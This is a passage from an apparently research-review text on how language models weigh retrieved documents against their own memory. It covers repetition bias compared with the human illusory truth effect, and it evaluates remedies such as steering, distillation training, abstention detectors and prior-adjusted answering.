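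According to *Memory vs. Context?*, the 2025 paper *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* found that "memory heads" and "context heads" can swap roles when the degree of conflict changes slightly. A head's role in one set of prompts is therefore a poor guide to its role in another, and changing a single head may not reliably move a model towards memory or context.

*Memory vs. Context?* also applied the logit lens to its prompts with false capitals. In every model family, the gap between the false capital and the remembered one became clear only in the second half of the layers. The first preference appeared earlier in Assefa and Cho's 30 questions, but the two studies measured different things, since a preference can appear long before it becomes decisive.

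Researchers have more recently looked for directions in a model's activations instead of individual heads. In *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?*, Lou, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave models questions alone, such as one asking for the capital of France, and the same questions after a passage that named a different answer, such as Lyon. They subtracted the average activations with the passage from the average without it, at the layer where the two differed most in direction. Adding the resulting vector to the activations at the prompt's last token favoured the remembered answer, and subtracting it favoured the passage. On questions with a substituted name in the passage, adding the vector raised the share of remembered answers from 33.7% to 56.8% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 32.8% to 80.9% in Gemma-2-9B.

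A direction built this way could simply mark that a passage is present. To check, Lou and colleagues built two more directions, one from passages that supported the right answer and one from irrelevant passages. The table shows how much steering with each direction raised the share of remembered answers, in percentage points.

| Dataset | Conflicting passages | Supporting passages | Irrelevant passages |
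|---|---|---|---|
| ParaConflict | 70.6 | 56.7 | 58.1 |
| MacNoise | 27.3 | 20.9 | 15.9 |
| MemoTrap | 17.0 | 4.6 | 8.2 |
| CounterFact | 18.4 | 10.1 | 13.1 |

The direction from conflicting passages had the largest effect on every dataset, and Lou and colleagues conclude that it captures more than sensitivity to context. But the direction from irrelevant passages, which contain no conflict, produced 48% to 82% of that gain. The three directions were also nearly parallel, with cosine similarities of 0.87 to 0.90, where 1 means identical. Most of the push towards memory therefore seems to come from undoing the effect of having a passage in the prompt.

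Conflict mattered more when steering towards the passage. The conflict direction raised the share of answers from the prompt by 14.8, 17.1, 27.3 and 3.3 percentage points on the four datasets. The irrelevant-passage direction raised it by 1.5, 6.6 and 17.8 points on the first three and lowered it by 5.7 points on the fourth.

Steering towards memory also lowered accuracy when there was no conflict. On questions that the models had answered correctly without a passage, accuracy fell from 100% to between 80.8% and 98.0%. A direction that only increased reliance on memory should not make answers from memory less accurate. This direction also cannot explain how a model chooses between two documents, because both are in the prompt and a push towards the prompt favours neither.

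### Whether the model uses the signal

A direction in a model's activations can predict its choice, and steering along that direction can change the choice, even if the model does not normally rely on the direction. Steering with a large multiple of a vector may produce activations that ordinary prompts never do. Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026), in *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*, tested whether the model relies on a direction by exchanging values that the model had produced itself.

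The researchers wrote prompts that made false claims about colours with high or low authority, such as "The grass is definitely purple" or a report of an unverified rumour that it is. Models followed the claim more often when the wording was confident. The researchers used prompts with true claims to find a direction for authority in the model's activations. They then ran matched pairs of false claims and swapped the two prompts' values along that direction at eight layers, leaving the rest of the activations unchanged. If the model uses this information, it should now follow the rumour more often and the confident claim less often.

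They report the result as gap closure:

gap closure = [(p′_L − p_L) + (p_H − p′_H)] / (p_H − p_L)

Here p_H and p_L are the rates at which the model follows the claim when its authority is high and low, and p′_H and p′_L are the same rates after the swap. In a made-up example, the model follows the claim 90% of the time when it is worded confidently and 10% of the time when it is presented as a rumour, and the swap changes these rates to 64% and 38%. Gap closure is then (28 + 26) / 80, or about 68%.

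That was the figure for Qwen2.5-7B, with 56% for Llama-3.1-8B and 30% for OLMo-2-7B. Random directions had almost no effect. The formula adds two changes, so complete success would score 200%. The average swap moved Qwen about 34% of the way from one kind of prompt to the other, Llama about 28% and OLMo about 15%. This is good evidence both that the models use the direction and that it accounts for only part of the effect.

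Shih and colleagues also found that a direction could identify authority almost perfectly yet have little effect on the models' choices. A direction learned from questions about countries distinguished high from low authority on questions about states, and vice versa, with an AUROC of at least 0.995. Authority changed the models' choices by 45 to 49 percentage points on these questions, but swapping values along the direction at any one layer changed them by at most 3.8 points. Swaps at several layers might have had more effect, although in an eight-layer test on questions about materials, a direction learned from another task closed only 9% of the gap, compared with 57% for a direction learned from those questions.

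Assefa and Cho's source-choice direction has passed the steering test but has not been put through the swap test. Exchanging the direction's values between two prompts on which Qwen chose different documents would show how much the choice normally depends on it.

Even a successful swap would not explain why the model chose one document over the other. The direction identifies the chosen document in the same way whether the model chose it for its position, its wording or its agreement with memory. Answers in the Qwen test also came about equally often from the two documents, so there was no primacy to trace. Yang and colleagues came closer to a cause. They ran each document alone in a prompt and compared those activations with the activations for the full prompt. At every layer, the full prompt's activations were closer to those for the first document, which is why their remedy for position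 bias acts on the activations. The similarity shows that primacy is present throughout the network, but it does not show what produces it.

An experimenter could test whether a cue acts through the source-choice direction by adding a second copy of one document and finding the layer where the score starts to move towards that document. If restoring the score to its value before the copy was added also cancelled the change in the answer, the copy's influence would pass through that direction.

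### From small models to large ones

The evidence for the source-choice and disclosure directions comes from models with 0.8 and 1 billion parameters. Assefa and Cho warn that larger models may spread the competition between documents over different layers or handle it mainly through attention. Lou and colleagues found that their context-versus-memory direction had a similar effect in most tests on four larger models. None of these studies measured activations in the leading commercial models, whose developers do not release the weights.

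Training data, like model size, can be an obstacle to generalising. Liao and Liang (2026), in *Shortcut Before Circuit*, trained 75 small models, each with 26 million parameters, on artificial documents that assign a value to an item, repeat it several times and then replace it once. The right answer is always the latest value, which also appears least often. A model could therefore answer every training question correctly by picking either the latest value or the rarest.

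All 75 models scored at least 99.9%. To separate the two rules, the researchers edited each test document so that the old value appeared once and the new one several times, with the right answer unchanged. A model that picks the rarest value should move towards the old value after this edit. Three models trained on the same kind of documents, with the same settings but different random seeds, moved that way on 9.8%, 47.7% and 97.7% of documents. A researcher who examined only one of these models could have confidently reported either rule, depending on which one it was.

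The amount of repetition in training had a more stable effect. When old values appeared at least five times, models on average became less likely to choose a value as it became more frequent, the reverse of the repetition bias in ordinary language models. In these documents, repetition was a sign that a value was out of date.

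## Comparison with illusory truth and fluency effects in people

Since the 1970s, psychologists have found that people rate a statement as truer if they have encountered it before, which they call the illusory truth effect. Naphade uses the same name for the finding that paraphrases of one document changed more answers than different documents did. Schuster and colleagues write that models' tendency to favor a repeated table "can be seen as a correlate" of the effect. If the cause is the same, research on people could help predict when repeated text will mislead a model. But the experiments on people use a different task, and models given that task do not consistently behave like people.

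### The experiments on people

Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino (1977), in *Frequency and the conference of referential validity*, had people rate how sure they were that each of 60 statements was true or false. All were plausible, but few college students would have known whether they were true. *That's just like, your opinion, man* gives two examples: a true one, that the wife of a Malaysian man jailed for drunkenness goes to jail too, and a false one, that divorce exists only in technically advanced societies. Participants gave ratings in three sessions, two weeks apart, and some statements appeared in every session. Ratings rose for the repeated statements, both true and false, and did not change for the rest.

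In later experiments on repetition, Begg, Anas and Farinacci (1992) distinguished a person's memory of who made a statement from the feeling that the statement is familiar. Schuster and colleagues cite these experiments as evidence that repetition can override a source's credibility, which could happen if someone remembers a claim but forgets that it came from an unreliable speaker.

A statement can also seem truer without any repetition. Reber and Schwarz reported in 1999 that people were more likely to accept a statement when its colour made it easy to read, and *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* cites several colour-contrast experiments with similar findings. Repetition may therefore increase belief partly by making a statement easier to take in.

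Knowing the answer does not remove the illusory truth effect, as Fazio and colleagues showed in 2015. *Does repetition increase perceived truth equally for conspiracy and trivia statements?* (Bowes and Fazio, 2026) cites that study for statements that contradict what people know. The effect likely persists because people often rate a statement by how easy it was to take in, without checking it against their knowledge.

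The effect can also last at least a month. Henderson, Simons and Barr (2021), in *The Trajectory of Truth*, tested 567 people immediately, a day, a week and a month after they first saw the statements, and found the effect at all four intervals. Overall, the average truth rating was 4.52 for repeated statements and 4.14 for new ones. Hassan and Barber (2021), in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, showed people trivia statements up to 27 times, and people rated the statements as truer the more often they had seen them.

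### How large the human effect is

*Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) combined 366 results from 182 studies with 31,184 participants. It measured the effect with Hedges' g, the difference between the average ratings of repeated and new statements divided by the standard deviation of the ratings. After a correction for the tendency of small studies to report larger effects, g was 0.37 (95% interval 0.30 to 0.44). If ratings follow a bell curve, the average repeated statement is rated higher than about 64% of new ones. A 2010 meta-analysis by Dechêne and colleagues of 51 studies published up to 2006 estimated 0.39 to 0.50, depending on the method.

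The correction matters because a review cited by Ye and colleagues found that 96% of studies of the effect reported statistically significant results, which suggests that some null results went unpublished. The effect also varied considerably between studies. The table gives some of the averages.

| Condition | Effect (g) | Number of results |
|---|---|---|
| People first judged whether each statement was true | 0.10 | 78 |
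| People first did an unrelated task, such as rating interest | 0.42 | 213 |
| People first only read or listened | 0.47 | 73 |
| Ordinary statements | 0.41 | 309 |
| News headlines | 0.17 | 43 |
| Repeated word for word | 0.36 | 350 |
| Repeated in different words | 0.63 | 16 |
| No sign of whether the statement was true | 0.43 | 287 |
| A sign at first exposure that it was false | −0.18 | 40 |

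The effect almost disappeared when people judged a statement's truth on first seeing it, possibly because this made them consult what they knew. A sign that a statement was false, such as an unreliable speaker or a later correction, reversed the effect on average, so people rated the repeated statement as less true than a new one. Repetition therefore does not usually override a source's credibility, although it did in the 1992 study. In Schuster and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, adding a second copy of a social media user's table made all 13 models switch away from a government agency's value. The comparison is loose because the prompt did not mark the user as unreliable.

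### Three explanations

The most common explanation is processing fluency, the ease with which a person takes in a statement. Someone who has seen a statement before reads it more easily the second time and takes that ease as a sign of truth. This is often reasonable, because fluency and truth frequently go together in the real world, and Hassan and Barber point out that people learn the association from experience. Ye and colleagues cite an experiment in which the effect reversed after people came to associate fluency with falsehood.

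A second explanation is familiarity. A person recognises a claim and takes this as a sign that it is well known or that several people have made it. Fluency can make a claim feel familiar, but people can also rate a claim as truer because it is easier to read, even when there is nothing to recognise. Memory for sources is also central to the familiarity account, since a familiar claim should lose its advantage if the person remembers that it came from a liar.

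The third, the referential theory, concerns links between memories. A statement about orchids and continents activates a person's memories of both, and reading it again strengthens the connections between them. The next time, the statement fits a more coherent network, so it seems truer. The theory predicts that repetition has this effect only when the statements agree in meaning. Reading that a firm makes pipe organs should not make it seem truer that the firm repairs them, if the two statements link the firm and the instrument in inconsistent ways.

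### What a model has in place of these

The table compares a typical experiment on people with the experiments on repeated documents.

| | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Repetitions minutes to weeks apart | All copies in the context at once |
| Where the first exposure remains | In memory, where details fade | In the prompt, complete |
| Question | How true is this statement? | Which of these answers is right? |
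| Compared with | A new statement | One copy, or several different documents |

Nothing in these tests corresponds to forgetting a source, because any source named in the prompt stays there beside its claim. Forgetting is not essential to the illusory truth effect, since people can show it even when the test follows immediately (g = 0.46). However, people usually do not have the earlier statement in front of them while they rate the later one.

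Fluency has at most a partial counterpart in language models. An ordinary model does the same amount of computation for every token, however predictable, so it has no equivalent of reading faster or with less effort. Some text is still more predictable to it, and it assigns much higher probabilities to the second copy of a table than to the first because it can copy the table from the context. But the experiments on wording found little sign that predictable prose persuades a model by itself. Colour contrast cannot affect a model that reads only text, because converting the text to tokens discards the colour.

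An experimenter could test whether predictability matters by repeating a table word for word in some prompts, and in others repeating its contents in an unusual order or in another language. If repetition affects the model's answer because the repeated text is predictable, the reordered or translated copies should affect it much less than the exact copies.

The referential theory fits a model's weights better than its context. *CogBias* (2026) compares the illusory truth effect with repetition in training data, which can make a model highly confident in false statements. Like the repetition people experience, this repetition is spread over many occasions and changes what is stored. By contrast, repeating a document in the context leaves the weights unchanged and has no effect once the conversation ends.

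The theory requires repeated statements to agree in meaning. Small models do not always meet this requirement within a prompt, since negating the false capital hardly changed the smallest Pythia model's answers.

People and models may be most alike in how they form the habit. People learn from experience that claims that are easy to process are usually true, and a model could learn from its training text that frequent claims are usually right. When training documents often repeated outdated values, Liao and Liang's models on average learned to avoid frequent ones. People in another study similarly learned to associate fluency with falsehood, although the two studies changed different cues.

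### Asking models to rate statements

Griffin, Kleinberg and colleagues (2023) ran the same experiment on people and on a model in *Susceptibility to Influence of Large Language Models*. They wrote 100 statements, such as "London is closer to New York than to Rome". They then recruited 1,000 people and simulated another 1,000 participants with text-davinci-003, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3. Each participant rated 32 statements from 1 to 6 for truth, interest, sentiment or importance, then rated a second set of 32, half of which they had already seen.

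GPT-3 kept no memory between prompts, so the researchers had to include the first phase in the second prompt. They listed each earlier statement with the model's rating, then asked for new ratings. They decided against training the model further on the statements because they thought that was more like learning facts at school.

They then fitted a line to the ratings of each statement:

r′ = r + offset + tilt × (r − 3.5)

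Here r is the average rating without earlier exposure, r′ is the average rating with it, and 3.5 is the middle of the scale. The offset is the gain for a statement rated 3.5, and a negative tilt means that statements already rated highly gain less. For truth ratings, people's offset was 0.26 and their tilt was −0.15. A statement people rated 2 when it was new would rise to about 2.49, while one rated 5 would rise only to about 5.04. GPT-3's offset was 0.54 and its tilt was −0.18.

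Repetition did not significantly change ratings of interest, sentiment or importance in people or GPT-3. This separates illusory truth from the mere exposure effect, in which repetition also raises other ratings, such as likeability. When the first task had been to rate truth, repetition did not change truth ratings in people or GPT-3. However, GPT-3's prompt contained its earlier truth rating, which it could have copied, so this similarity is weak evidence of a shared cause.

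GPT-3 was also a poor substitute for people in other ways. For example, it gave "Spiders have exactly six legs" an average truth rating of 6.0, the maximum, while people gave it 2.0.

In *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?*, Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák (2026) tested four newer models on the same statements. Each model played a social media user who saw five feeds of four posts and could comment on, share or ignore each post. One statement appeared in every feed. Within the same conversation, the model then rated that statement and three new ones from 1 to 7. The researchers collected 336,000 ratings by varying the statement, the other posts, the attribute rated, and the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is.

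The table gives the offsets from both studies, measured at the middle of each scale. The people and GPT-3 used a six-point scale, and the other models used a seven-point one. The figures for the three open models are from runs at temperature 1.

| Rating | People | GPT-3 | Gemma-3-4B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | GPT-5-nano |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 0.26 | 0.54 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.26 | −0.06 |
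| Importance | −0.11 | 0.00 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| Sentiment | −0.04 | 0.03 | 0.59 | 0.45 | −0.23 | −0.07 |
| Interest | −0.03 | −0.20 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.02 | −0.12 |

Bouleimen and colleagues conclude that Gemma shows an illusory truth effect and Qwen a mere exposure effect. They base this on a second analysis, which averages over all the statements. Repetition raised Gemma's truth ratings by 0.98 and its next most affected rating, sentiment, by 0.70, while Qwen's importance ratings rose more than its truth ratings (1.18 against 1.01). They suggest that Gemma is the most realistic of the four for simulating how people respond to misinformation.

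I think the table counts against that suggestion. Repetition raised all four of Gemma's ratings, and for a statement in the middle of the scale, importance rose as much as truth. In people, only truth rose. On these figures, Llama-3.1-8B is the closest to people, although its sentiment ratings fell and its truth ratings rose by only 0.10 on average across all statements. That average is also uncertain, because the analysis counts repeated runs as separate evidence even though their ratings were nearly identical.

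GPT-5-nano's truth ratings showed no effect of repetition. The four models each came from a different developer and varied in size and training, so the study cannot show why their results differed. The other posts in the feed accounted for about as much of the variation in ratings as the statements did (25% and 24%), so different posts could also have changed the size of the effect.

### Whether the name fits

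Schuster and colleagues included three of these models, Gemma-3-4B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, among the 13 they tested with repeated tables. All three switched to the value in the repeated table, but repetition raised Llama's truth ratings much less than those of the other two. This suggests but does not establish that a model can follow a repeated document without rating repeated statements as much truer, because the tables described fictional entities, whereas Llama may have known whether some of the rated statements were true.

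Naphade's result is further from the human experiments than Schuster and colleagues' is. Hasher and colleagues compared repeated statements with new ones, whereas Naphade compared several paraphrases of one document with several different documents, so both of Naphade's conditions repeated the same answer. A human equivalent would compare people who read one argument ten times with people who read ten different arguments. Paraphrasing alone is not a problem, because people also show the effect when a statement is reworded.

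Both studies show that extra text supporting an answer makes a model more likely to give that answer, but neither had the model rate how true the repeated claim was or checked whether repetition also raised other ratings. The illusory truth effect in people is similar, but a model could produce this result by copying the most frequent answer, without anything like a judgement of truth. I would call the result repetition bias, and keep "illusory truth" for tests in which a model rates the same claim after different numbers of exposures.

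A direct test would measure how repetition affects both truth ratings and choices between contradictory claims in one model. An experimenter could mention a claim about a fictional person once or several times early in a long conversation, ask the model to rate the claim's truth and importance, and then show it a document that contradicts the claim. If one process causes both effects, the claims whose truth ratings rise most with repetition should also be the ones the model keeps most often when the document contradicts them.

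### Other cues that people and models weigh differently

People and models also seem to judge sources differently. Schuster and colleagues cite research in which people found men more credible than women, and those with academic titles more credible than those without. The models also slightly preferred sources with titles, but their slight gender preferences mostly favored women. People trusted usernames made from a first and last name more than invented ones, while the models' preferences were mixed. Schuster and colleagues were surprised that these traits had so little effect on the models.

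The human results come from separate studies that used different tasks, so the comparison is better evidence of a difference in pattern than in size. The comparison also concerns the traits of the person named as the source, not those of the reader.

People tend to treat scientific references and a neutral tone as signs of credibility, but neither made web paragraphs more convincing to the models that Wan and colleagues tested. Giving the same edited paragraphs to people and to current models would show how much of this difference remains.

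## Ways to weaken these cues

Researchers have proposed ways to weaken these cues by changing the prompt, the documents, the model's weights, its activations, or the rule that turns its output into an answer. They have tested most of these remedies, but with different models, conflicts and metrics, so a larger reported gain does not necessarily mean a better remedy.

### Telling the model to ignore repetition

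The simplest remedy is an extra instruction. Schuster and colleagues told all 13 of their models to work out which sources support each option and how credible those sources are. They added, "Simple repetition of information should not influence your choice." The conflicts were the same as before, between a government agency's table and a social media user's.

The instruction strengthened the preference for more credible sources and weakened the effect of a repeated table. In the Qwen models, it countered a second copy from the same user more than a table from a second user, which is sensible because a second user is a new source. But Llama-3.1-70B was the only model in which it fully restored the ranking of sources seen without repetition.

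Leaving out the sentence about repetition weakened the effect only slightly, so most of the benefit probably came from telling the models to weigh credibility. That instruction can hide a repetition bias without reducing it. Suppose a copy moves a model's preference 30 points towards the user. If the instruction raises the government's lead from 10 points to 35, the model will favour the government even with the copy present, although the copy has as much influence as before.

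The wording of instructions also matters. For some checks, Naphade told models to "treat all documents fairly", but did not report a separate result for this instruction. A model that took it literally might give every paraphrase of one document the same weight as any other document, which would make the bias worse.

### Changing what the model reads

Naphade recommends removing duplicates, randomising document order and deliberately retrieving documents that disagree, but did not test any of these as a remedy.

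Schuster and colleagues acknowledge that removing duplicates would have worked in their experiment because the copies were exact. They warn that it would be harder in a real system, and wrong to do without considering the source. Two pages that independently give the same date support it more than one page does, so software that discards one as a duplicate loses that support. Similar wording is weak evidence of copying here, because two reporters who independently check a date will write nearly the same sentence.

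A compromise is to keep one copy of the text and list everyone who published it. When Schuster and colleagues put two usernames above a single table, the models kept their preference for the government source. Listing the publishers shows that several sources agree without repeating the text, but it still overstates the support if one publisher copied another.

Yang and colleagues tested shuffling the documents, and the first document still contributed the most. Running the model on several document orders and combining the answers is more promising. Researchers do this to measure bias, and the results of Han and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how well it would reduce that bias.

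Their six models gave the same answer in both document orders for 81.4% of the health pairs, and that answer was right for 67.7% of all pairs. A system that answered only when the two orders agreed would be right on about 83% of the questions it answered, compared with 77% if it answered every question with the documents in a random order. Checking for agreement requires running every question twice. Ten documents have more than 3.6 million possible orders, so larger sets would require testing a sample of the orders.

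In the same study, adding an opposing page lowered accuracy from 91.6% to 77% when the original page was right and raised it from 42.5% to 77% when the original page was wrong. On these figures, adding an opposing page improves overall accuracy only if the original page is wrong more than about 30% of the time. In a system that usually retrieves correct pages, deliberately retrieving opposing ones would make the answers less accurate, though it might make the system more likely to report a real dispute.

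### Training a model to ignore copies

Schuster and colleagues also trained Gemma-3-4B to give the same answer whether or not a table appeared twice. They used distillation, in which a student model learns to reproduce a teacher model's output. The teacher was the original Gemma with its weights fixed, and the student was the same model with about 16 million additional trainable parameters.

Each training example had two versions of a prompt. U contained two conflicting tables with named sources, and R was the same prompt with one table repeated. The student learned by minimising

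L = λ · KL(teacher on U ‖ student on U) + (1 − λ) · KL(teacher on U ‖ student on R)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when they match. For the two answer options here, it is

KL(p ‖ q) = p(A) log[p(A)/q(A)] + p(B) log[p(B)/q(B)]

The part weighted by λ keeps the student close to the original model when nothing is repeated. The part weighted by 1 − λ pushes the student's answer to the repeated prompt towards the teacher's answer to the unrepeated prompt. The teacher is never given the repeated prompt, so the student does not learn the teacher's repetition bias.

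Suppose the teacher and student both give A a probability of 0.60 without repetition. When B's table appears twice, the student's probability for A falls to 0.30. The KL for the repeated prompt is 0.6 log(0.6/0.3) + 0.4 log(0.4/0.7), or 0.19. If training raises the student's probability for A on that prompt to 0.55, the KL falls to 0.005.

The main text gives λ as 0.2, so the repeated prompt has four times the weight of the unrepeated one. The appendix gives λ as 200, which would make the weight on the repeated prompt −199 and reward the student for moving away from the teacher. The appendix value is probably a mistake or a different way of writing the weights, but anyone repeating the experiment would need to resolve the difference.

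The training data were 1,500 conflicts about 12 fictional entities, attributed to newspapers and individual people. After the main training, the researchers trained for another 200 steps on the unrepeated prompts alone to restore the original source preferences. They tested the trained model on the other 361 entities, using government and social media sources, which did not appear in training. The table shows averages over seven runs, in percentage points.

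| Sources in conflict | Government lead, before | Government lead, after | Shift from repetition, before | Shift from repetition, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government and no source | 29.6 | 21.5 | 45.9 | 9.55 |
| Government and social media | 3.4 | 9.1 | 33.2 | 7.2 |

Training reduced repetition bias by 79.2% against the unsourced table and by 78.3% against the social media user's table. The model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the government over no source. Its preference for the government over social media nearly tripled, so training changed the source preferences it was meant to preserve.

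Only the "after" figures come from prompts that include the instruction to weigh credibility, so the comparison does not separate the effect of training from that of the prompt. The instruction alone was not enough for Gemma, so training must have contributed.

Each run took less than an hour on one graphics processor, so the method needs little compute, but it requires access to the model's weights. The student was trained only on exact copies of short tables, so it may still be swayed by paraphrased copies. It may also have learned to discount a second independent source that uses the same words. The method preserves any preference for the first table, because the teacher's answers to the prompts without repetition show the same preference.

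### Steering towards an even reading

Yang and colleagues tried to correct position bias by changing a model's activations while it answers. Their method requires no training and no correct answers. They set aside a fifth of ContextConflict for calibration and ran each of those items once with all its documents and once with each document alone. A document that is alone in the prompt has no advantage from its position, so the average of the single-document activations serves as a neutral reference. The steering direction at each layer is

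u = (μ − c) / |μ − c|

Here μ is the neutral reference and c is the activation for the full prompt, both averaged over the calibration items. The researchers then added u to the model's activations at every step of the answer.

The table compares this with context-aware steering, which makes a model rely more on the prompt as a whole without favouring any document. The results are for Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-OSS-20B. Higher accuracy is better, and a lower balance score means the model uses the documents more evenly.

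| Conflict and measure | Llama, no steering | Llama, even reading | Llama, more context | GPT-OSS, no steering | GPT-OSS, even reading | GPT-OSS, more context |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty reasoning, accuracy | 24.8 | 37.0 | 34.2 | 35.7 | 45.7 | 42.1 |
| Misinformation, accuracy | 27.5 | 35.4 | 31.8 | 51.8 | 56.0 | 52.6 |
| Time, accuracy | 19.5 | 38.7 | 34.7 | 63.2 | 64.1 | 65.5 |
| Ambiguity, balance | 41.5 | 30.8 | 35.7 | 39.8 | 28.8 | 33.4 |
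| Granularity, balance | 34.4 | 25.8 | 28.7 | 21.8 | 24.0 | 23.9 |
| Perspective, balance | 36.9 | 27.7 | 33.5 | 34.5 | 32.0 | 31.3 |

Steering helped Llama on all six types of conflict. The largest gain was 19.2 points on conflicts over time, but context-aware steering produced 15.2 of those points, so most of the gain does not depend on correcting position bias. GPT-OSS gained less, and its granularity summaries became slightly less balanced.

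The share of claims that the documents supported fell by 1 to 5 points in both models on every type with a right answer. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the models combining documents instead of restating them. The models may also have made more unsupported claims, and the study does not distinguish between these explanations.

The method works only with open weights, slows the model down, and has not been tried on models larger than 20 billion parameters. Drawing equally on every document is also a poor goal when one is much better than the others. The researchers suggest weighting each document's expected contribution by the reliability of its source.

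### Declining risky answers

Han and colleagues let the model answer and then decided whether to withhold the answer. The simplest rule is to withhold the least confident answers, but confidence does not reveal wrong answers when the only page in the prompt is wrong. They therefore trained a small classifier, the detector, to estimate r, the probability that an answer is wrong despite high confidence (above 0.7). It uses the model's confidence and related measures, together with numerical representations of the question and the pages. The conflict-aware score is

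s = (1 − α) · c − α · r

Here c is the model's confidence, and α was 0.5 in the main tests. In a hypothetical example, an answer with a confidence of 0.98 and an estimated risk of 0.60 scores 0.19, while one with a confidence of 0.80 and a risk of 0.10 scores 0.35. A system that withheld the lower-scoring answer would withhold the one the model was more confident in.

The table shows accuracy on the remaining answers, averaged over the six models. The researchers set the cut-offs on the training data, so the shares are targets.

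| Share answered | Incorrect page only: confidence | Incorrect page only: conflict-aware | Incorrect page first: confidence | Incorrect page first: conflict-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 40.1% | 47.2% | 75.9% | 79.6% |
| 50% | 40.4% | 60.8% | 77.6% | 88.0% |
| 25% | 39.2% | 72.6% | 79.7% | 94.1% |

Before rounding, the gains with only the incorrect page were 7.2, 20.4 and 33.4 points. With both pages and the incorrect one first, they were 3.6, 10.4 and 14.4 points. At the 25% target, the confidence rule answered about 40% of questions because the cut-off could not separate many nearly identical confidence values. This overshoot does not explain the large gain with only the incorrect page, since Llama-3.1-8B and Meditron3-8B had closely matched shares and still gained 33 and 36 points.

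A more serious problem is that the researchers trained a separate detector for each condition. The detector for the incorrect-only condition was trained on prompts that all contained just the incorrect page, but a deployed system would not have the information that its only page was incorrect. If it did, it could ignore the page. Without documents, the models were right on 82.4% of all questions, while the detector achieved 72.6% and answered only about a fifth of them.

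An alternative detector, trained to predict a large drop in confidence compared with the correct-only prompt, was worse at identifying errors than raw confidence. With only the incorrect page, its AUROC was 0.460, compared with 0.478 for raw confidence and 0.718 for the main detector. With the incorrect page first, its AUROC was 0.581, compared with 0.655 for raw confidence and 0.725 for the main detector.

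The detectors may also have recognised questions from training. The 920 pairs come from only 81 questions, and Han and colleagues do not mention keeping pairs from the same question together when they split the data. If they did not, a detector could have learned which questions a model tends to get wrong. Training one detector on a mixture of conditions and testing it on new questions would address both problems.

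When there are two pages, answering only if both orders give the same answer might work better than the detector. This agreement check is about 83% accurate and answers 81% of questions, while the detector is 79.6% accurate and answers 76%. The check also requires no training and no knowledge of which page is wrong. The comparison is rough, because the detector's figures come from a fifth of the pairs and the agreement figure is an estimate from published averages.

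### Stating how often the documents are right

Some methods adjust the balance between the documents and the model's memory as it writes. Context-aware decoding scores each possible next token as

(1 + α) · log p(token | question, documents) − α · log p(token | question)

A larger α moves the answer further towards the documents. A variant called AdaCAD raises α when the two probability distributions differ more. Pham and Tran tested it on GRACE, their set of Wikidata questions with altered contexts. When the context was wrong, AdaCAD's average α for Llama-3.1-8B was 0.375 if the model knew the answer and 0.367 if it did not. The size of the difference between the distributions indicates that there is a conflict but not which side is right.

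When given 267 wrong contexts for questions that Llama could answer without a document, AdaCAD gave a wrong answer 69.7% of the time, compared with 19.9% for an ordinary prompt. It also scored highest of all the methods when the context was right, so it increases the influence of both correct and incorrect documents.

Pham and Tran propose instead that the model keep both answers until it can use a stated prior to choose between them. Before answering, the model writes notes from memory about the facts in the context, including any it judges to be wrong. It does this six times, because a fact that appears in every run is more likely to be real knowledge than one that appears once. A small network estimates how reliable each note is, and the model then reports the answer from the context separately from its own.

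A classifier gives each candidate answer a probability of being right. It learned from data in which a quarter of the contexts were right, so the system adjusts the probability of any answer that came from the context:

logit P′ = logit P + logit π − logit 0.25

The logit of a probability p is log(p / (1 − p)), and π is the share of contexts that the operator expects to be right. The system gives the most probable answer if that answer's probability is above 0.5 and otherwise declines to answer.

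Suppose the context dates the Prison Break premiere to May, the model's notes date it to April, and the classifier gives May a probability of 0.30 and April 0.60. With π at 0.25, the system answers April. If the operator raises π to 0.75, the odds of May increase ninefold, its probability rises to 0.79, and the system answers May.

The example also shows a flaw in the formula, which leaves April at 0.60 although the two dates cannot both be right. If May has a probability of 0.79, April's should fall to about 0.18. The system still chooses correctly here, but when π is very low, it could withhold a remembered answer that deserved a higher probability.

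The researchers scored systems by the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, and declining to answer counted as zero. On GRACE, their system scored 45.3 with Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and 35.0 with Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 29.4 and 27.5 for the best competing methods. When they varied the share of right contexts from 10% to 50%, their system led the best competitor by 21 to 26 points with Qwen and by 4 to 12 with Llama. In these tests, they set π to the true share, but an operator would have to estimate it, for instance by checking a sample of retrieved contexts.

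Results on other data were more mixed. On *ClashEval*, where 89% of the documents contained altered answers, the Llama version beat an ordinary prompt by 11.1 points but still scored −29.1, so it gave more wrong answers than right ones. A method that ignored the document and often declined to answer scored −9.5. On questions about housing law, the Qwen version scored 2.0 and an ordinary prompt 11.4. The model mostly got these questions wrong without help, so it had little useful knowledge to elicit.

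The full system took 5.2 seconds per question with Qwen and 6.3 with Llama. Writing the notes once instead of six times cut these times to 3.7 and 5.3 seconds. It also lowered the scores to 41.6 and 31.7, which were still higher than those of the competing methods on GRACE.

A single π describes the context as a whole, so it cannot be used to choose between two documents in that context that contradict each other. That would require a separate estimate of how often each source is right.

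### Consistency, accuracy and disclosure

These remedies have different goals, and a model can meet one without meeting another. A consistent model gives the same answer when a page moves or appears twice, an accurate model gives the right answer, and a model that discloses conflicts tells the user that the documents disagree. For example, a model that always answered May 30 to the Prison Break question would be consistent but always wrong, while one that always replied that the pages disagree would disclose every conflict without answering anything.

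Schuster and colleagues' training method improves consistency, but their tables describe fictional entities, so the experiment cannot show whether accuracy also improves. Withholding risky answers makes the remaining ones more accurate, but a user who gets no answer does not learn why. Pham and Tran have their model report both answers, but when a task needs one answer, the classifier picks one or declines to answer.

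A summary that draws equally on two documents can still blend their claims without saying that they conflict. Assefa and Cho addressed this directly by steering a small model to mention the conflict.

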